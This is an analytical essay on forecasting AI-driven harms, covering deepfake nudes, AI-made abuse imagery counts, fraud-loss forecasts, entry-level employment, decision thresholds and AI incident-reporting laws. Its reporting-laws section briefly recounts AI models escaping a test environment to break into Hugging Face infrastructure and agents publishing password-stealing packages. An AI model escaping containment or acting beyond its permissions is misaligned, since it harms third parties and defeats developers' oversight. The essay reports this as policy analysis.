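In 2019 the Amsterdam company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost double its count from December 2018. Sexual videos made up 96% of the total, and every person shown on the websites devoted to them was a woman. Politicians were worried about a different harm, the effect of deepfakes on elections.

The 96% is a share of only what Deeptrace could find, and some of the sites it searched existed only to host this material. The figure also doesn't measure severity, since one political fake could in principle do more damage than a thousand others. But it was a good indicator of what people wanted to use the technology for.

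A 2020 report by the same company, by then renamed Sensity, gave a better idea of who the victims would be. It described a Telegram bot that removed clothes from photos and had targeted more than 100,000 women. The 2019 videos mostly showed celebrities, but in a poll of the bot's users, 63% said they were interested in women they knew in real life. A forecaster could have used that poll in 2020 to predict the problem that schools began to report in 2023.

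Surveys have since measured how far deepfake nudes have spread. Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, asked 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 about them in late 2024. About 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and one in eight said they knew someone who had been targeted. If the sample were random, the first figure would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. The second is much less useful for estimating prevalence, because one victim in a school of 1,000 could lead hundreds of pupils to say they know someone affected.

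UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of those countries, the share was one child in 25. Children can only report the images they know about, so the true figures may be higher.

This harm has become widespread by the survey test of population scale. The surveys don't show how fast it grew, because they covered different ages and countries and asked different questions. Officials who want a growth rate need other data, which are harder to interpret.

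### What the Internet Watch Foundation's counts can show

The trend in AI-made abuse material is less regular when the Internet Watch Foundation's figures for 2024 and for video are added to its image counts for 2025 and the first half of 2026, given earlier. Those image counts alone look like the start of a steep rise. The children shown in the 2026 images were mostly girls aged between seven and 13, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

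| Period | AI images | AI videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7,644 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,512 | 3,440 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | – |

The 2024 figure counts images contained in 245 reports and may not be comparable with the later figures. If it is comparable, the number of images fell by 41% in 2025 before rising again. Offenders may have moved from images to video as the tools improved, or analysts may have spent more time on video. Either way, someone forecasting from images alone would have missed the increase in video, which was the largest change.

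The count depends on where analysts look as well as how long they spend searching. They assess reports from the public and search for material themselves. In one month in 2023, they found more than 20,000 AI images on a single dark-web forum. They selected 11,108 for assessment and judged 2,562 to be both criminal and realistic, which is more than half the total for all of 2025. Finding or losing access to one forum could therefore change the annual count more than a real change in offending.

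The statistics may also count AI images that look exactly like photographs as photographs. The undercount of AI images would then grow each year as the images became more convincing.

The counts show that at least 6,310 such images were in circulation and that the foundation found them faster than it had the year before. To estimate growth in the harm, analysts would have to search the same places for the same number of hours every six months and report those results separately. The Report Remove figures don't depend on analysts' searches, though they have the other weaknesses described earlier.

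### Deloitte's fraud forecast

In 2024 Deloitte's Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Its article opened with a Hong Kong employee who had sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Deloitte based the forecast on the FBI's complaint data and its own assumptions about how quickly criminals would adopt AI, not on a count of such cases.

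Deloitte's $40 billion is best read as a forecast of all internet crime losses in a world where criminals have AI, though news stories often describe it as losses to AI fraud. The broader reading fits the forecast's starting figure, because the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $12.5 billion in losses in 2023 from internet crime of every kind, including scams that didn't involve AI.

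A forecaster needed no theory about AI to reach a similar number. Reported losses had grown from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or about 37% a year. Continuing that growth gives

$$12.5 \times 1.37^4 \approx 44 \text{ billion dollars in 2027}$$

Most of that earlier growth happened before ChatGPT existed. Deloitte's forecast requires growth of 34% a year, slightly slower than the old trend. (The article gives 32%, but that rate would lead to only $37 billion.)

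| Year | Old trend continued | Path to Deloitte's $40 billion | Recorded by the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $17.2 billion | $16.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $23.6 billion | $22.2 billion | $20.9 billion |
| 2027 | $44.6 billion | $40.0 billion | – |

The forecast was very close for 2024 and about 6% too high for 2025. To reach $40 billion, losses would now have to grow by 38% in both 2026 and 2027. They grew by 26% in 2025, and two more years at that rate would give about $33 billion. The FBI usually publishes each year's total the following spring, so the official 2026 figure isn't available yet, and the forecast can't be settled until 2028.

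For 2025, the FBI also reported about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of roughly $890 million, or 4% of the total. This is a poor estimate of AI's role. It is probably low, because many victims can't tell that AI was involved, but it also includes losses from some scams that would have worked without AI.

One part of the forecast already looks much too high. Deloitte thought losses from email fraud could reach $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted AI aggressively. Losses in the closest FBI category, in which criminals impersonate a company's managers or suppliers, were $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024. AI is very good at writing such emails, so one would have expected an early effect here. Perhaps these crimes were always limited by something other than the writing, such as the need for a bank account where criminals can receive the money and withdraw it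 before anyone notices.

Victims report only a fraction of what they lose. The Federal Trade Commission has estimated that Americans' true fraud losses in 2023 were between $24 billion and $158 billion, depending on how much goes unreported. By the upper estimate, losses had passed $40 billion before Deloitte made its forecast. A fair test of the forecast therefore has to use the same complaint series throughout.

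Total fraud losses from previous years were the early signal that worked best. They predicted that fraud would keep growing, but neither they nor the growth that followed can show whether AI was responsible.

### Entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. The longest of those deadlines is May 2030. Three months later, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published what might be the first sign of such a change, in a paper called *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*

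The study used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, covering several million workers from January 2021 to July 2025. It divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could do and tracked employment in each group by age. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% from late 2022, while it rose for older workers in the same occupations. Employment fell most among young software developers, by nearly 20%.

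A company in trouble might cut junior staff for reasons unrelated to AI, so the economists also compared groups within the same company. In simplified form, their model for each age group is

$$\ln(\text{expected workers}_{f,g,t}) = a_{f,g} + b_{f,t} + c_{g,t}$$

where f is the firm, g the exposure group and t the month. The first term is the firm's usual number of workers in that group, and the second absorbs anything that affects the whole firm in a given month. What remains, c, is the change that workers with the same exposure share across firms. Suppose a firm has 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in unexposed ones. A year later it has 78 and 90. The firm has cut both groups, but exposed jobs have fallen by a further 13%, since 78 is 87% of 90.

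The study's own estimate for the most exposed young workers was also a relative decline of 13%, which a revision raised to 16% that November. A relative decline can come partly from growth in the comparison group, such as young people finding more work in care homes, so the figure doesn't mean that AI destroyed 16% of the exposed workers' jobs.

The main reply is that other changes affected the same occupations at about the same time. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021, then cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Software job postings began to fall before ChatGPT came out. A tax change that took effect in 2022 also made developers more expensive to employ, because companies could no longer deduct their salaries as research costs in the year they paid them.

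Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The term b accounts for a shock to the whole firm, but a shock to one kind of job across many firms is included in c, along with any effect of AI. Later hiring data may help separate the two, because Congress restored the tax deduction for domestic research in July 2025. If the tax rule was an important cause, hiring of young developers should have started to recover.

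Studies of the wider labour market found much smaller effects. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University reported that the mix of occupations in the US was not changing unusually fast compared with earlier waves of technology. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours. These results conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. The Danish workers already had jobs, so the study would miss harm to graduates who were never hired because companies had stopped recruiting them. Workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs are also a small part of the labour force, so even a large fall in their employment would barely change a national average.

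Two analyses from early 2026 fit the idea that the problem lies in hiring. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen mostly because fewer found such jobs when they entered the labour market, rather than because of layoffs. In March, Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers since late 2022, but they estimated a 14% fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations, though this was only just statistically significant.

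The forecast remains unresolved. Payroll data gave a clear signal within months that something had changed for a particular group, but the cause is still in dispute. Amodei's version will also be hard to score unless someone defines "entry-level white-collar job" before 2030. A more useful question would be whether employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations will be at least 25% below its late-2022 level in 2028, with no similar fall in the least exposed fifth.

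### Comparing the four cases

Falling costs, the usual reason for predicting that AI will make a harm more common, explain the outcomes only in part.

| | Cost to the person responsible | Demand | Ease of detection | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | Already low without AI | Strong among campaigns, but few voters change sides | Public fakes are fairly easy to find, lost votes are not | Regulators, broadcasters, platforms |
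| Sexual images | Fell from hours of skilled editing to a few clicks | Strong before the tools were good | Victims may never see images shared privately | Makers of apps and models, app stores, schools |
| Fraud | Fell for cloned voices and fluent messages | Strong, because it pays | Losses are visible, AI's part seldom is | Banks, phone companies, police |
| Entry-level jobs | A subscription costs far less than a salary | Depends on how well AI does the work | Jobs are easy to count, causes are not | Employers, governments |

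AI also made political fakes cheaper, but campaigns could already afford the few hundred dollars they cost. Making fake sexual images had taken skill. A teenager who could not have edited a convincing nude in 2018 could make one with an app in 2024, and many people wanted to. San Francisco's city attorney counted 200 million visits in the first half of 2024 to 16 websites that generate such images.

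The cases also differ in how many people the fake has to convince. A deepfake has to change thousands of minds to swing most elections, while a scam has to convince only one person who controls some money. A sexual image can humiliate its victim even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. This would explain why crude early fakes already did serious harm to women while much better fakes had no clear effect on elections. Total counts of deepfakes, including the counts behind the six-phase model, don't show this difference because they combine all three uses.

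A harm can rise and fall very quickly when one company controls the tool. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, after users discovered that it would undress people in photos. X restricted the feature within weeks. No company can impose similar restrictions on image models that people run on their own computers, or on a labour market in which millions of employers make separate decisions.

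All this is an explanation fitted after the event, and four cases are too few to test it. Only three have an outcome, and the role of AI in one of those is disputed. With three cases that didn't all end the same way, a yes-or-no trait assigned by coin toss has a one in four chance of separating the harms that spread from those that didn't. With four such traits to choose from, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

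$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^4 \approx 68\%$$

The cases are also famous ones, so they have the same selection bias as the remembered scares described earlier. The idea about how many people a fake has to convince is worth testing. Forecasters could rate 20 new kinds of AI-made fake on that question now, publish the ratings with a probability that each harm will reach a stated level by 2029, and then check whether the ratings helped predict the outcomes.

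## How strong should a warning be before anyone acts on it?

The amount of evidence an official needs depends on the planned action. A weak signal can justify adding a survey question, but taking a feature away from millions of users requires a much stronger one.

### When is it worth acting?

Let p be the probability that a harm becomes widespread, C the cost of acting now, and L the loss that acting would prevent if the harm did spread. Someone who acts pays C whatever happens. Someone who does nothing faces an expected loss of p × L. Acting is the cheaper choice when

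$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Meteorologists use the same rule for decisions such as whether to salt a road before a possible frost. L includes only the loss the action would prevent. If a harm would cost $200 million and the action would stop half of it, L is $100 million.

Suppose adding a question about a new AI harm to a national survey costs $50,000. If the harm spread, the data might let the government respond sooner and avoid $20 million of damage. That is 400 times the cost, so the question is worth adding if the harm has more than a one in 400 chance of spreading. Withdrawing a chatbot feature might cost the company and its users $40 million and prevent $100 million of damage if the harm spread, so it is worth doing only if the chance is above 40%. An official who thinks the chance is 5% should add the question but not withdraw the feature.

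The company's threshold may be very different from the official's. If the company would bear $30 million of the cost of withdrawal but only $10 million of the damage, its ratio of cost to damage is 3, and withdrawing would lose it money even if the damage were certain.

### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose an agency monitors 100 possible harms, of which 5 will spread. Its test catches 80% of those 5 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 95. The agency gets 4 true alarms and 9 or 10 false ones, so the chance that a flagged harm will spread is

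$$\frac{4}{4 + 9.5} \approx 30\%$$

That is six times the original 5%. It is still too low to justify withdrawing the feature, but high enough for a cheaper step such as a study. Drug regulators also treat a crossed threshold as a reason to investigate. The harms the test did not flag still have about a 1% chance of spreading, which is above the 0.25% threshold for the survey question. The agency should therefore ask about all 100 harms without waiting for an alarm, if the survey has room.

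A stricter test might wrongly flag only 2% of the harmless cases but catch only half of the real ones. An alarm would then mean a 57% chance of spread, enough to withdraw the feature, but the agency would miss two or three of the five harms. The agency could instead require two alarms from different sources. If both sources were as accurate as the original test and their errors were independent, two alarms would mean a 77% chance. But one newspaper story can raise both complaints and searches, so the second alarm may add very little evidence.

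The 5% in this example is invented, and the biased sample of 88 supposed false alarms described earlier can't supply a real figure.

### An alarm that adds up small increases

A cumulative-sum alarm, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, detects a lasting rise too small to stand out in any single month. It keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

x is the number of reports in month t, and k is a reference value between the normal level and the level the analyst wants to detect. The alarm goes off when S reaches a chosen threshold. In this invented series, reports average four a month at first and eight from month 4. k is 6.

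| Month | Reports | Reports minus 6 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 9 | +3 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | +2 | 8 |
| 9 | 10 | +4 | 12 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 6 delays the alarm from month 5 to month 7 but greatly reduces the number of false alarms. If reports stayed at an average of four a month and varied only by chance, the lower threshold would give a false alarm about once every three years and the higher one about once every 30 years. An agency monitoring 100 such harms would get roughly 32 false alarms a year with the lower threshold and three with the higher.

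A simpler rule, such as waiting for a single month with ten reports, does worse. It would not trigger until month 9 and would still give a false alarm about once every ten years.

Publicity and growing use can both set off this alarm. If use grows by 5% a month and the harm rate stays the same, four reports a month become about seven within a year. The analyst should therefore raise k in line with exposure. The analyst should also correct the latest months for reporting delay, or the total will rise too late.

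### How much does waiting cost?

A harm that doubles every four months doubles three times in a year, so it grows eightfold during a year's delay. The time left before a harm reaches a given size is

$$\text{time left} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target level}}{\text{current level}}\right)$$

If a harm affects 1,000 people a month and doubles every four months, officials who want to act before it affects 64,000 a month have six doublings, or 24 months. A survey that takes 8 months followed by a rule that takes 12 would leave 4 months to spare. If the harm doubled every three months instead, the rule would come two months too late. Reporting delays also use up some of this time. Reports of driverless-car incidents are delayed by an average of 170 days, during which a harm that doubles every four months would grow about 2.6-fold.

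Early growth often doesn't last, as the vaping injuries showed, so these calculations can exaggerate the cost of waiting. Waiting also has a benefit if better evidence is coming. Suppose a survey due in four months will settle whether the harm is spreading. If the harm is real, withdrawing the feature then would prevent $80 million of damage, compared with $100 million now. If p is the probability that the harm is real, acting now has an expected net benefit of 100p − 40, in millions of dollars. Waiting, then acting only if the harm is real, has an expected net benefit of p × (80 − 40). Acting now is therefore better only if p is above 67%, compared with 40% if waiting for the survey weren't an option. If the harm grew so fast that withdrawing in four months would prevent only $50 million of damage, the threshold would fall to 44%.

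### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

In the action rule, C rises over time while L falls, because some of the damage has already happened, so acting later requires stronger evidence. Withdrawing a feature in its first month might cost $2 million and prevent $100 million of damage if the harm spread, which puts the threshold at 2%. Two years later, withdrawal might cost $40 million and prevent $60 million, which raises the threshold to 67%.

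If only 5% of suspected harms spread, 19 out of 20 early withdrawals would remove a harmless feature, which weakens the apparent case for acting early on very little evidence. It is also easy to underestimate what users lose when a feature is withdrawn early, because nobody yet knows how useful it would have become. If it would eventually have brought users $150 million of benefits, withdrawing it was a mistake even if the harm was certain to spread.

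Collingridge proposed keeping decisions easy to reverse instead of relying on better forecasts. For a chatbot, this could mean releasing a feature to 1% of users first or keeping the previous version available. This approach works less well once users are attached to a product, as the grief over GPT-4o's withdrawal showed, and hardly at all for image models that anyone can download.

### Scoring a warning that worked

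A warning can look wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might misread the new year's date, and few serious failures followed. Countries such as Italy also had few problems, as critics pointed out, despite preparing much less. But they used a lot of software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired, so their experience doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had acted.

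Publishing separate forecasts for action and inaction, as suggested earlier, makes scoring fairer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a harm will spread if nobody acts and a 15% chance if the company restricts a feature. The company restricts it, and the harm doesn't spread. The 15% forecast applies, and its Brier score is 0.02. Scoring the 60% forecast instead would give 0.36.

The 60% forecast then goes unscored, which gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. A frightening forecast is likely to prompt action, and once someone acts, nobody can prove it wrong. One remedy is to ask for short-term forecasts as well. If a new rule takes a year to start, a three-month forecast can usually be scored before the rule has any effect, though publicity may already have changed people's behaviour. Another is to introduce a measure in randomly chosen regions first and score the no-action forecast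 in the others. Delaying the measure in those regions would be hard to defend if the harm kills people, but reasonable if the measure is a school lesson about fake images.

### What the new reporting laws cover

Reports from AI companies could reveal harms that journalists miss. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some of these reports, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third US state with such a law.

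| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026, but see below | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
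| What the public gets | No required publication | No required publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

The two state laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only "critical safety incidents". New York's law, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines four types. The first two are the theft of a model and the loss of control over one, and both count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The fourth is a catastrophe itself, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by a model without human supervision, or a model evading control.

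A chatbot could therefore contribute to thousands of separate suicides without its developer having to report any of them under either state law. Fake nudes of classmates and voice-cloning scams would normally fall outside the laws too.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes any death or serious harm to health that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", as well as serious breaches of fundamental rights. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems as in force since 2 August 2026. But in the amended Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published, the rules that decide which systems are high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. It is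 unclear whether companies have to report anything before those dates.

Most high-risk systems already on the market on those dates will be exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. Reports will probably rise for several years as companies replace old systems with new ones, even if the new ones are no more dangerous.

The reporting duty for general-purpose models depends heavily on how companies interpret it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident that May in which its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian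 health portal. A forecaster can't assume that an incident will almost certainly be reported just because reporting is compulsory.

None of these laws gives the public access to the reports themselves. California exempts them from its public-records law (SB 53, copy on the legal site CounselStack), and New York does the same. The EU's authorities must keep the information they obtain confidential, and Mengesha and colleagues note that no EU body has to combine or publish the reports.

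California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Yearly summaries are too slow to give early warning of a fast-growing harm. They also don't have to include the number of users, which an analyst would need to calculate a harm rate.

California may soon change its definition. A state executive order asks officials to recommend one that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach, and LawAI wants it to include near misses too. A broader definition would make the reports much more useful, but the count would jump when it took effect, so analysts would have to treat the figures before and after as separate series.

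### Arguments against earlier action and wider reporting

Companies object that wider reporting would take up their time without making anyone safer. In Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association says California's reporting requirements are vague and not tied to measurable standards. His complaint has some force, since a loosely worded duty to report "AI harm" could produce counts as misleading as those from the CyberTipline's "Generative AI" box. But vagueness justifies a clearer definition rather than a higher threshold. LawAI recommends naming observable events, such as a model escaping its developer's controls, so that companies don't have to judge whether an incident raises the risk of catastrophe.

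A company's records of its own failures can also become evidence against it in court. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) argues that this makes accident reporting politically difficult. A company that must report everything it finds may decide to look less carefully. LawAI therefore wants the law to require developers to maintain reasonable systems for detecting incidents.

Fear of fines deters people from reporting voluntarily, so incident reporting systems rarely manage both to teach people about failures and to punish those responsible, according to a review of nine US industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). Aviation separates the two functions. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs a voluntary reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration and can guarantee anonymity to people who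 report. An equivalent for AI might uncover many failures that are never reported to New York, which can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation.

Publishing a detailed account of how someone got round a chatbot's safeguards could help others do it, and publishing details of a suicide could identify the person who died. These are good reasons to keep full reports confidential, but they apply much less to totals. A regulator could publish quarterly counts by type of harm, along with the number of users. With only a few developers covered, people might guess which company was behind a count of one, so the regulator would have to combine small categories.

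Lower thresholds for action can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. If a company responded to a weak signal by stopping its chatbot from discussing suicide, it would prevent some bad replies, but some users would lose the only place they were willing to talk about it. Public warnings can cause symptoms, as the New Zealand antidepressant reports suggest, and people who have heard many false alarms may ignore a real one. C should include all of these harms, which raise the threshold for public warnings and restrictions far more than for quietly collecting better data.
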